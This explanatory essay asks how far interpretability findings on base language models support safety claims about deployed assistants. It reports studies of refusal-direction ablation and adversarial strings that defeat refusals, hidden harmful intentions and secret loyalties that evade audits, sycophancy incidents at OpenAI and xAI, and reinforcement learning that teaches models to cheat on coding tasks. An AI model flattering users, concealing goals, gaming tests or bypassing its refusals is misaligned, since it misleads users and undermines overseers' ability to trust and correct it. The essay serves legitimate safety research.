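# Whether findings about base language models justify safety claims about deployed AI assistants

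## Base models, chat models and deployed assistants

A base language model is a neural network that continues a text by repeatedly producing a likely next word. ChatGPT, Claude and similar AI assistants begin as base models. Their developers train them further to answer questions and follow instructions, then build the resulting model into a product. Much of what researchers know about the inner workings of language models comes from studying base models, but the safety claims that matter to the public are about the assistants.

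One such claim is that an assistant will not agree with a user's false statement. For example, if a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks for confirmation, the assistant should answer that the capital is Canberra. Researchers call the tendency to go along with the user sycophancy. They cannot observe it directly in a base model, because a base model has no user, only a stretch of text in which one person may be talking to another. But studying the base model could give them part of an explanation. They might find that its internal state differs between true and false statements, whoever makes them, or that some component raises the probability of next words that fit an opinion stated earlier in the text. Either finding would be relevant to the claim, but how relevant depends on what the developer does to the network afterwards.

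### How developers make an assistant

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing time. The developer splits a very large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and trains the network to predict each token from the ones before it. For a text x₁, x₂, …, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), in which each term is large when the network gave a low probability to the token that came next. Predicting tokens well can be difficult. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that correctly continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires some version of the multiplication algorithm.

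Olmo 3, a model family, gives the clearest public view of the whole training process because its developers released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on code, mathematics and question answering, and then 50 or 100 billion tokens that extend the length of text the model can handle. These stages took about 47 days for the larger model, and everything after them took about nine. The developers included instructions and reasoning traces in the midtraining data to prepare the model for later training. A model labelled "base" may therefore already have been trained on examples of assistant behaviour.

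Post-training turns this network into an assistant, usually in several steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the network to imitate good answers in example conversations. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these as ideal responses written by people or by existing models. Preference training needs only comparisons, in which a judge picks the better of two answers. In one version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first trains a separate reward model to predict the judge's choices. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, says that a reward model's training set contains thousands of ranked comparisons. The developer then adjusts the language model so that answers the reward model scores highly become more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language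 model directly on the comparisons.

When a program can check an answer, with a unit test or an exact match, it can supply the reward for reinforcement learning in place of a learned judge. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, says that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and reinforcement learning against a program teaches judgment. Real pipelines combine these methods. Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before answering, went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. OpenAI combines reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the resulting behaviour. The signal for whether users like the answer is obviously relevant to sycophancy.

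The chat model is the set of weights that post-training produces. A deployed assistant is that model in use, together with other components that don't change its weights. The developer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed in the model's input before the conversation. Tools such as web search add their results to the input as text, and a memory feature can add notes from earlier conversations. Filters, often separate classifiers, block some requests or stop some answers from reaching the user, and monitoring flags suspicious use.

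### One question in two formats

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku is a production model, but the prompt's form suits a base model well. The word "Fact" makes a true sentence likely, and the text stops where the answer belongs, so "Austin" is the natural next word. If the prompt were a question instead, a base model might answer it or continue with a second quiz question, since either would make a plausible document.

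A chat model receives the question inside a chat template. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* shows the template for Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. In that template, a marker that opens a turn and the label "user" would come before the Dallas question. A closing marker would follow the question, then another opening marker and the label "assistant". The published example then has an empty pair of markers for the model's reasoning. The input stops there, and the model writes what follows. If there is a system prompt, it goes first, in its own turn.

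Chat models, like base models, work by continuing a sequence of tokens, which is the central point of *Chat templates*, Hugging Face's guide for programmers. But post-training ties the assistant's behaviour to particular markers, and Hugging Face warns that using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse. The input can also make a base model behave somewhat like an assistant. Marks and colleagues describe how Askell and colleagues in 2021 got a rudimentary assistant out of a language model by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. Because the two kinds of model overlap in behaviour, a comparison between them has to track whether the weights differ, the input differs, or both.

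### The parts of a transformer

These models are transformers, which keep a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Each layer reads from it and adds its output back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each attention layer has many attention heads, which work in parallel to move information from one position to another. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process the information within a single position.

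In the Dallas prompt, the model has to produce its answer at the word "is", and that position holds no information about Dallas until an attention head brings it there. Information travels only from earlier positions to later ones. Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread* that when a prompt presents a text and then asks about it, whatever the network has worked out about the text must reach the answer through the positions after it. In a chat model, those positions include the template's markers between a user's false statement and the assistant's reply.

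A feature is a direction in the space of these vectors that represents a recognisable concept or function, such as "Texas" or "this speaker is flattering someone". A circuit is a mechanism drawn as a graph whose nodes are heads or features and whose edges are their influences on one another. The circuit that Lindsey and colleagues traced for the Dallas prompt runs from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Elhage and colleagues developed their account on toy models with at most two layers and no MLP layers, when GPT-3 already had 96 layers. Their description of the residual stream also applies to large models because it follows from the architecture, but a circuit may not carry over because it depends on the learned weights.

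### Tools for looking inside

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read some property off a model's activations. The easiest one to build takes the difference between two averages:

v = (mean of h over true statements) − (mean of h over false statements)

Here h is the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer and position, and the product v·h scores a new statement. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) finds a truth direction in this way on one set of statements and tests it on others. A successful probe shows that h contains the information, but not that the network uses it.

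To find out what the network uses, researchers have to interfere with it. In activation patching they copy an internal state from one run into another. Du and colleagues use three runs, with a prompt that asks the model to label a statement TRUE or FALSE:

1. They feed in a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France", and record the activations at every layer and position.
2. They do the same for a false one, "The city of Seattle is in France".
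3. They run the false statement again, but replace the vector at one layer and position with its counterpart from the true statement, and measure log[P(TRUE)/P(FALSE)].

If the answer changes to TRUE, that location carries information the answer depends on. Repeating the third run for every layer and position shows which locations carry such information. The two runs can also come from different networks. Patching a base model's activations into the chat model directly tests whether the chat model can still use them.

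Ablation means taking something out and seeing what breaks. For an attention head, researchers can set the output to zero or to its average. For a direction v they first scale it to length one, giving u, and then subtract whatever part of the activation lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

Arditi and colleagues (2024) did this with a direction for refusal, and chat models that had refused harmful requests began to comply.

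Steering adds a direction:

h′ = h + λv

The number λ sets the strength of the push, and a negative λ reverses its direction. Marks and colleagues cite Templeton and colleagues (2024), who made an assistant sycophantic by injecting a sycophancy feature into the model's activations. A large λ can push the network into states that no ordinary text would produce, so a dramatic effect at high strength is weak evidence of how the assistant normally comes to flatter people.

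All of this requires a direction to work with, and single neurons are a poor source, since most of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

The vectors dᵢ are the dictionary's features, b is a constant, and training keeps nearly all the weights aᵢ at zero for any given input. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it. For example, a feature that responds to passages of flattery gets the label "flattery". This label is a hypothesis until someone tests it by steering with the feature or ablating it.

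### From a finding to a safety claim

Suppose researchers find a direction in a base model that separates true statements from false ones. To support a safety claim about a deployed assistant, the finding must still hold after the base model is trained into a chat model, and after the chat model is deployed as an assistant. Researchers must also show that this fact about a mechanism supports a conclusion about safety. Any one of these three steps can fail even if the other two hold.

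Whether a finding about a base model holds for the chat model depends on the mechanism. Du and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that the truth direction stayed much the same and still worked when applied to the post-trained models. The refusal direction changed, and the one they derived from the base model had limited effect in the chat model. The same group, using similar methods on overlapping sets of models, thus got opposite results for two properties that matter to safety, so evidence that one mechanism transfers is poor evidence about whether another does. Checking requires both sets of weights, and outsiders often lack one of them. Ettinger and colleagues note, for example, that Qwen 3 32B has no released base model. Marks and colleagues also raise the possibility that features left over from pretraining are easier to interpret than those that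 post-training creates. If so, researchers would mostly find features that carried over from the base model, and would overestimate how much carries over.

Post-training can also change the behaviour that a safety claim is about. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic; it validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI describes such updates as new post-training, which suggests that this one left the base model unchanged. If so, a study of the base model would have had the same results before and after the update, and would not have revealed the problem.

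The same episode shows how much can change between the chat model and the deployed assistant. Before OpenAI rolled the update back, it edited the system prompt to mitigate much of the harm, and the assistant's behavior improved without any change to the weights. OpenAI had also seen user memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Instructions can also cause harm. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update had brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. One told the bot to reply "just like a human" and another to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. According to xAI, these instructions made Grok echo whatever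 views were already in the thread, which resembles agreeing with a user's false statement. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* notes that xAI blamed the system prompt rather than the underlying model. xAI has an incentive to prefer that explanation, but it says it identified the lines through ablations and other experiments, which is at least the right kind of test. If the account is correct, even a thorough study of the chat model under its usual instructions would have missed the problem.

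Even when a finding and a safety claim concern the same model, the claim may not follow from the finding. Laubrock compared what probes could read in six base models and their post-trained versions with the answers the models gave. Probes for the truth of negated statements performed at or near their ceiling in every model, but several base models did not use this information in their answers. Post-training corrected those answers. When the task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text, probes separated the two well, but post-training made the models' own answers less sensitive to the difference on average. An assistant may therefore answer well or badly even when probes perform well on its base model.

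The gap is wider still for the claim about false statements. A model can represent a statement as false, label it false in a quiz, and still agree with a user who insists it is true. The probe and the quiz measure what the model can do, whereas the claim is about what the assistant tends to do with real users. To support that claim, researchers have to show that the truth direction still governs the reply when agreeing would please the user, and then measure how often the assistant agrees with false statements.

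## Why researchers study base models, and why laboratories moved to their own products

For years, most detailed work on mechanisms used base models, mainly for practical reasons, even though much can change between a base model and an assistant. Since 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have turned to larger models and to the chat models people use, and independent researchers have partly followed.

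### The case for base models

Anyone can download the weights of GPT-2, and the smallest version runs on an ordinary computer. Researchers can read and change every activation, and sceptics can repeat their experiments on identical weights. Products are less stable; for example, OpenAI changed GPT-4o in April 2025 without changing its name, then withdrew the change.

Prompts for base models are also simpler. A researcher can give the model half a sentence and read the answer from the next token, whereas a chat model receives the same half-sentence inside a template and may reply by asking what the user wants.

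Finally, a base model has a single training objective. If researchers find an odd component in it, they can ask how that component might have helped to predict text. In a chat model, the component might also come from training to imitate written answers or to score well on a reward model, and developers often publish little about either.

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of fully open base models built for research. The developers trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and a second set of eight on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Within each set, every model received the same text in the same order, and the developers saved each one at 154 points during training. Researchers can therefore look up exactly what text a model had received by the time a mechanism appeared.

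Researchers can also rerun part of the training with different data. Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% or 21% of training with most pronouns made feminine, and the resulting models scored lower on a test of gender bias. They also found that, starting 45% of the way through training, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters tended to do better on questions whose terms were common in the training data. This pattern was largely absent from smaller models. Outsiders cannot run either experiment on Claude or GPT-4.

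### A circuit in GPT-2 small

The standard example of what a base-model study can show dates from 2022. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

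GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. To find the heads that mattered, the researchers worked backwards from the model's output using path patching, a refinement of activation patching. They replaced one head's output with its value on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along a chosen route, such as the direct route from that head to the model's output. If the model's preference for Mary fell, the route mattered. They measured the preference as a difference in logits (the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities), which averaged 3.56.

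The main circuit has three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has already occurred. Another group, the induction heads, supplies the same information by a different route.
2. At the final word, "to", S-inhibition heads pick up this information and reduce the attention that later heads pay to "John".
3. Name mover heads, also at "to", then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

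The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. One class pushes against the right answer, and Wang and colleagues speculate that it keeps the model from being too confident, since next-word prediction penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A single training objective makes this kind of explanation possible. The researchers were surprised to find another class, the backup heads. When they disabled all the name mover heads, the backup heads took over, and the preference for the right name fell by only 5%. A small effect from disabling a component is therefore poor evidence that the component does nothing.

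Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average. The circuit alone kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. But when they searched for the most damaging sets of heads to remove, they found sets that affected the circuit and the whole model very differently. The gap reached 3.09, nearly as large as the original preference, so the circuit leaves out parts of the model that it uses for the task. They also did not explain the MLP layers, although disabling all of them after the first makes the model fail at the task.

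Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict when the model would fail. If the model finds the answer by spotting the repeated name, repeating Mary as well should cause more errors. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect, so the added sentence alone was not the cause. The researchers concede that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

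Researchers can still run the task on exactly the same model. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small scored 79.7%, within the expected range. That is lower than the 99.3% from 2022, probably because the scoring was stricter. Mary had to be the most likely next word overall, not just more likely than John.

### What base models leave out

The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit performs a task with no user, no instruction and no request to refuse. People who use ChatGPT or Claude never interact with the underlying base model, and a study of grammar in GPT-2 small has no direct bearing on whether an assistant agrees with false statements.

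Wang and colleagues defend such work by comparing GPT-2 small to a model organism in biology, a species studied closely because some findings about it hold for others. That is a fair argument for looking for the same kinds of mechanism, such as backup heads, in any transformer. It is weaker support for a safety claim, which depends on a particular mechanism in a particular assistant. When they took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, they found that a small set of heads again drove the output directly, but unlike in GPT-2 small, some of those heads attended to neither name.

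Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, measured how much carries over from smaller to larger models in the same family. They learned a simple map between the two residual streams:

h_large ≈ h_small P + b

Here P is a matrix and b a constant vector. They used the map to move an SAE from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to one with 160 million. Starting further training from the transferred SAE saved 30 to 50% of the computation needed to reach a high standard. Without further training the results were worse. Between Gemma 2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, transferred SAEs left 21 to 42% of the variation in the activations unexplained. Vectors that switch the language of the model's reply transferred well for some languages and badly for others. So work on small models makes work on larger ones faster, at least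 within a family and over modest differences in size, but researchers still have to check each feature.

Researchers also need a model that is capable of the behaviour they want to study. Pythia was trained on about 300 billion tokens, roughly a twentieth of the largest number used to pretrain an Olmo 3 model. Pythia and GPT-2 small are poorly suited to studying the planning that a current assistant does during long tasks. The base models of the leading assistants would be better, but Anthropic and OpenAI do not release those of Claude or GPT-4, so outsiders cannot separate what these models learned in pretraining from what post-training added.

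### The move to production models, 2024 to 2026

Companies can study their own models, and in 2024 they began to publish such work at scale. Anthropic's interpretability team had recently shown that sparse autoencoders could find readable features in a one-layer transformer, but a major worry was that the method would fail on large models. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They specify that they studied the fine-tuned model then in production, and add that the method also works on the base model.

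Anthropic's researchers found features related to deception, sycophancy and dangerous content. They warned against reading much into these features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. That difference remains even when researchers study the product's own weights. Readers also had to take more on trust, since Anthropic withheld even the model's size for safety and competitive reasons.

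A month later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI published similar work on GPT-4, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They trained an SAE with 16 million features. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power. They used passages of 64 tokens, which is shorter than many system prompts, and admit that this may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviours.

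OpenAI released the SAEs it had trained on GPT-2 small, but for GPT-4 it released only an online viewer of the features. Outsiders could look up a GPT-4 feature but could not use it to steer the model or test its label. They could repeat the work only on GPT-2 small, which is a base model.

In March 2025 Anthropic moved from features to circuits, which Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One circuit makes the model decline by default to answer questions about people it does not recognise. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) discusses this circuit alongside the company's training against made-up answers, so researchers would naturally look for it in an assistant but probably not in a base model. Even for a prompt of a few dozen words, a person needed several hours to understand the circuits, and the method gave satisfying insight for only about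 a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

Two months later the company released the method as software for open-weight models. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), participants in its fellowship programme led the project with Decode Research. Outsiders still could not trace Claude, and the software worked only on models for which someone had trained transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate an MLP layer using readable features. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, offered transcoders for two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. The software's package page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, now also lists Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss 20B, and base and chat versions of Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

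The Gemma 3 transcoders belong to Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind announced in December 2025. It covers the base and chat versions of all five Gemma 3 model sizes. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025) lists more focus on chat models among the main changes in the release, although the team had by then made basic SAE research a lower priority.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) made the chat dictionaries in *Gemma Scope 2* by training each base model's dictionary further on the chat model's replies to real users' prompts. This takes less compute than training new ones and makes the base and chat dictionaries easy to compare. But because both start with the same entries, a close match between them is weaker evidence that the models are alike than a match between separately trained dictionaries would be. A feature that post-training created also has no entry of its own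 to start from.

Open releases continued in 2026. In April, Neuronpedia featured circuit-tracing graphs for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. The tracing includes attention, which Anthropic's 2025 method had treated as fixed. Neuronpedia also features newer tools from Anthropic, including Natural Language Autoencoders, and the Assistant Axis, a project for monitoring and stabilising a model's character. Stabilising character is hardly an issue for a model that only continues text.

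Open chat models such as Gemma 3 are a reasonable compromise. Outsiders can use them to replicate results, compare a model before and after post-training, and study replies to users. But they are not the leading products, and a laboratory experiment does not reproduce a product's system prompt, memory and filters. Evidence from Claude is more relevant to whether Claude agrees with false statements, even if outsiders cannot verify all of it.

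Researchers can check their tools on base models, which can reduce how much they have to take on trust. In Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, a team trained transcoders on GPT-2 small to see whether they would recover a number-comparison circuit that other researchers had already described. Recovering a known circuit gives some reason to trust the same tool when a company uses it on a closed model, though the tool may fail on a model far larger than GPT-2 small.

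Famous circuits are becoming less useful for testing AI systems that do interpretability research, because those systems may only be repeating published findings from their training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces GPT-5's account of the IOI circuit, which names the main types of head and cites the published research, but wrongly credits Anthropic with work done by Redwood Research and UC Berkeley.

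### Why "base" is now a blurred label

Training data causes a similar problem for base models themselves. The Pile dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so Pythia's training data contain no ChatGPT conversations. Text collected from the web today can include AI assistants' answers in forum posts, articles and public datasets such as OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which supplied the user prompts for Gemma Scope 2's chat dictionaries. Unless a developer filters out these answers, a new base model can learn how an assistant typically replies before post-training begins.

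Some developers also add assistant-like text to the training data on purpose, as Olmo 3's developers did during midtraining. The term "base model" therefore covers both Pythia, whose training data predate modern assistants, and models already trained on examples of following instructions.

The training data of recent base models includes assistant text, which makes some findings about these models more relevant to assistants but harder to interpret. If a recent base model apologises and declines a request, the mechanism behind the reply may well resemble the one in the finished assistant. But comparing the two will understate the effect of training on assistant text, because both models have had some of that training. Researchers could see a small difference and conclude that ordinary text prediction produces the behaviour, when examples of assistants in the training data produced it.

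Researchers can partly check this by comparing base models from before and after ChatGPT, for instance on how often they refuse harmful requests, but such models also differ in size and in the rest of their data. A cleaner test, based on the pronoun experiment on Pythia, would be to rerun the last part of pretraining twice from the same checkpoint, once with assistant transcripts and once with other text in their place, and see whether the mechanism appears in both models. This requires the training data and a checkpoint from before the transcripts were added, which developers of open-weight models often do not release.

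## Arguments about what post-training changes: capabilities and dispositions

Outsiders can seldom rerun a developer's training to see what it changed, so they often have to rely on a general theory of post-training to judge how well a base-model finding applies to the deployed assistant. These theories conflict, and the conflict is easier to follow when claims about capabilities are separated from claims about dispositions.

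A capability claim is about what a model can do or represent under some input. A disposition claim is about what it tends to do under the conditions in which people use it. Write p(b | x) for the probability that a model shows behaviour b on input x. A capability claim is true if p(b | x) is high for at least one input that somebody could realistically find. A disposition claim is about an average:

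rate of b = Σ D(x) · p(b | x)

Here D(x) is the share of real use in which the input is x, and the sum runs over all inputs. Developers use post-training to change p. The product built around the model changes D, for example through its system prompt. A study of the base model measures neither the final p nor D.

A capability survives post-training if even one input can still elicit it, so capabilities often survive. Marks and colleagues describe near-nonsense strings, found by Zou and colleagues in 2023, that make chat models comply with harmful requests. Post-training had taught these models to refuse, but they could still produce the answers.

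Safety claims come in four types: that a model has a capability, that it lacks a capability, that it has a disposition, and that it lacks a disposition.

| Claim | Example | What a base-model finding can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Capability present | The assistant can tell that "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false. | Real but incomplete evidence, since post-training usually keeps what the base model learned. |
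| Capability absent | The assistant cannot write a working recipe for a nerve agent. | Weak evidence, since later training or tools may supply what was missing. |
| Disposition present | The assistant usually corrects a user's false statement. | A possible mechanism, but not how often the assistant does it. |
| Disposition absent | The assistant does not sabotage the code it writes for users. | Almost nothing on its own. |

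A capability that a model clearly has may not show up in use. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 alone outscored the second group by 16 points. In a later trial with the same cases, the doctor and the AI assessed each case separately, and the AI then combined the two assessments. Accuracy was 82–85%, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources. Lin concludes that evaluators should test the configuration people use, not the base model.

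### Why absence is hard to show

To show that a model lacks a capability, researchers have to rule out every input that might elicit it. If they studied the base model, they also have to show that post-training doesn't add the capability, and the evidence on whether post-training can do so is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues (2025), who found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are uncommon in pretraining data. They also cite Donoway and colleagues (2025), whose small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning. Tools can add a capability without any training. In an example from Lin, a model connected to genetics databases scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

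Findings about a base model could in principle support a claim that the deployed assistant lacks a dangerous capability. Suppose a developer removed a dangerous subject from the pretraining data, and researchers then fine-tuned the base model on that subject as hard as they could but still got nothing useful from it. That would be decent evidence that ordinary post-training won't supply the capability by accident, though a search tool still might.

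Claims that a disposition is absent are even harder to support, because a behaviour can be rare and still matter. If an assistant sabotaged one coding task in 100,000, a test of 1,000 tasks would miss it about 99% of the time. Pretraining may also prepare a disposition that the base model doesn't show. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an attempt to instil chosen values in a persona from the first token of pretraining. On a test of those values, the resulting base model scored 52.1%, against 49.3% for an ordinary one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a separate measure of misalignment, it did better throughout pretraining, but only by 3.9 points on average. Most of the gap appeared after fine-tuning that tied the assistant to the persona, so testing only the base models would have suggested that the method did very little.

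### The persona selection model

The persona selection model (PSM), which Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026, gives a reason to expect findings about base models to carry over to assistants. According to PSM, a base model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, in order to predict text by and about people. These include real people, fictional characters and the AIs of science fiction. Post-training then refines one of these personas, the Assistant, and users mainly interact with this character. Under PSM, post-training can also teach new skills, such as the syntax for calling Anthropic's tools, but the network is still predicting what a particular character would say. Marks and colleagues do not claim the idea is new, as others had been discussing it since at least 2022.

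On this account, each training example is evidence about the Assistant. If the developer rewards a reply, the Assistant becomes more like the sort of character who would have given it. In the strictest version, which Marks and colleagues call "fine-tuning = conditioning", the process resembles Bayesian updating. For a character c and training examples (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ):

P(c | training) ∝ P(c) · P(y₁ | x₁, c) · … · P(yₙ | xₙ, c)

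The base model supplies P(c), the weight each character has before post-training. Suppose the odds are a million to one in favour of a frank character over a flatterer, so a researcher sampling the base model would probably never come across the flatterer. Suppose also that the flatterer is twice as likely as the frank character to give each reply that the raters prefer. After 20 examples the odds are about even, and after 30 they are about a thousand to one in favour of the flatterer. Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, and Marks and colleagues think the strict version is somewhat too strong. But the example shows that even if PSM is right, not finding a disposition in the base model is weak evidence that the assistant will lack it, because the training data largely determine which of the base model's characters users get.

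PSM's predictions about mechanisms are more useful. If the Assistant is a character, the network should represent its traits with the same features it uses for people in novels and forum posts. A developer could then use ordinary text about liars to find a direction for deceit in the network's activations, and monitor that direction in the assistant. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition or resentment, so they are cautiously optimistic about audits that look inside models.

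Several results fit this prediction. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually work well on its chat version, and the Assistant Axis, a direction that marks assistant-like characters, already exists in base models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits taken from base checkpoints still steer the post-trained model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) finds that probes read emotion as accurately from base models as from chat models, although post-training rearranges how the network represents it. This last result supports only a capability claim because it comes from probes.

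Such evidence makes PSM look better supported than it is if inherited features are easier to interpret than new ones, which Marks and colleagues acknowledge may be true. For example, if half of a chat model's features were new, but researchers could interpret 40% of the inherited features and only 10% of the new ones, then 80% of the features they understood would be inherited. Marks and colleagues call this bias a form of the streetlight effect. To correct for it, researchers would need to know how much of the chat model's behaviour the interpretable features leave unexplained.

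### A test of the theory

PSM also risks being flexible enough to explain opposite results. It accounts for the finding that models trained to write insecure code behave maliciously in other conversations, because people who plant vulnerabilities are often malicious. But if the models had stayed pleasant, a supporter could have said that most people who write insecure code are merely careless. Supporters can reasonably reply that many of the training examples looked deliberate. Even so, researchers learn more from testing a prediction than from explaining a result afterwards.

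Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, tests one such prediction. If post-training selects a character that the base model already knows, the base model should be able to recognise that character's writing. Amram gave the chat version of Olmo 3 7B a system prompt with a secret desire to harm the user, along with an instruction to act helpful, harmless and honest. The model then answered everyday dilemmas, such as what to do about a cashier who has handed over $20 too much in change. Amram filtered out any answer that seemed harmful or unusual, and had the base model score the rest under two short descriptions of the assistant:

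Λ(x) = log P(x | assistant secretly wants to harm the user) − log P(x | ordinary assistant)

The score is positive when the base model finds answer x more likely from the harmful assistant. Amram added up the scores of 30 answers and measured how well the totals separated the two sources, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The base model reached 0.94. When Amram asked the chat model which prompt had produced the answers, it scored 0.36, which is worse than chance, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.48. The base model also distinguished a secretly harmful assistant from one that secretly wanted to be the user's closest friend (0.88), so it was detecting more than the presence of a secret.

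The signal carried over between model families. A Qwen base model scored 0.82 on Olmo's answers, while Qwen's chat model scored only 0.61 even though it had the exact system prompts. Amram suggests that base models resemble one another because developers train them on similar text, while post-training varies more between companies.

This is good evidence for reuse. The way a hidden intention affects ordinary advice seems to come largely from pretraining, as PSM predicts. The experiment can't show how often an assistant would have such an intention, because Amram put it in the prompt. Detecting the intention also required guessing it correctly in advance. A vaguer description, of an assistant with some hidden intention, was just as likely to flag answers from a model that openly loved owls, so it was mostly detecting that the model had been given a system prompt. Intentions that come from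 training may be much harder to find. Amram cites Lamerton and Roger (2026), who fine-tuned a model to have a narrow secret loyalty and found that audits without access to its internals largely failed, even when the auditors generated text from its base model.

### Fine-tuning as a different policy

Lin puts more weight on what fine-tuning changes. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alter the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, which gives the model a different policy, the rule that sets how likely each response is to a given input. Politeness and refusals are therefore not a removable layer on top of a neutral base model, as many people imagine. The base model isn't neutral either, because it already reflects the slant and gaps of its training text.

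Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with public weights. In the official app, it refuses questions about the 1989 Tiananmen protests or gives the party line, partly because of its weights and partly because of filters on the company's servers. A sensitive question in the middle of a longer request can also make it stop reasoning step by step, so its disposition to censor interferes with a capability. Independent groups have since fine-tuned the model on uncensored answers or edited the weights most closely tied to censorship. They report that it lost much of the censorship and kept most of its abilities.

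The case rules out the view that post-training adds only a thin, detachable mask, but it is compatible with PSM, because Marks and colleagues also think that post-training changes the weights. PSM and Lin's account differ over how far the base model limits what post-training can produce. Under PSM, the resulting model should resemble some character from the pretraining text, and a model that avoids talking about Tiananmen does resemble a cautious official. Lin's account sets no such limit. Stable behaviour that fits no human, fictional or AI character would support Lin's account, unless it was simply a mistake. If base models kept predicting how chat models behave in situations their developers never trained for, that would count against treating the chat model as essentially new.

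### What reinforcement learning may do to the character

Reinforcement learning challenges PSM more than imitation does, because the reward can depend on the result alone, regardless of what kind of character would produce it. *RL creates split personas*, an essay that offers a framework but no new experiments, argues that the assistant's character may come to depend on the setting. Suppose a coding exercise gives a high score for cheating. The model then learns both that cheating is acceptable in general and that it is acceptable in exercises like this one. Other training removes much of the general lesson but leaves part of the narrow one, so the model behaves well in conversation but cheats on difficult coding tasks.

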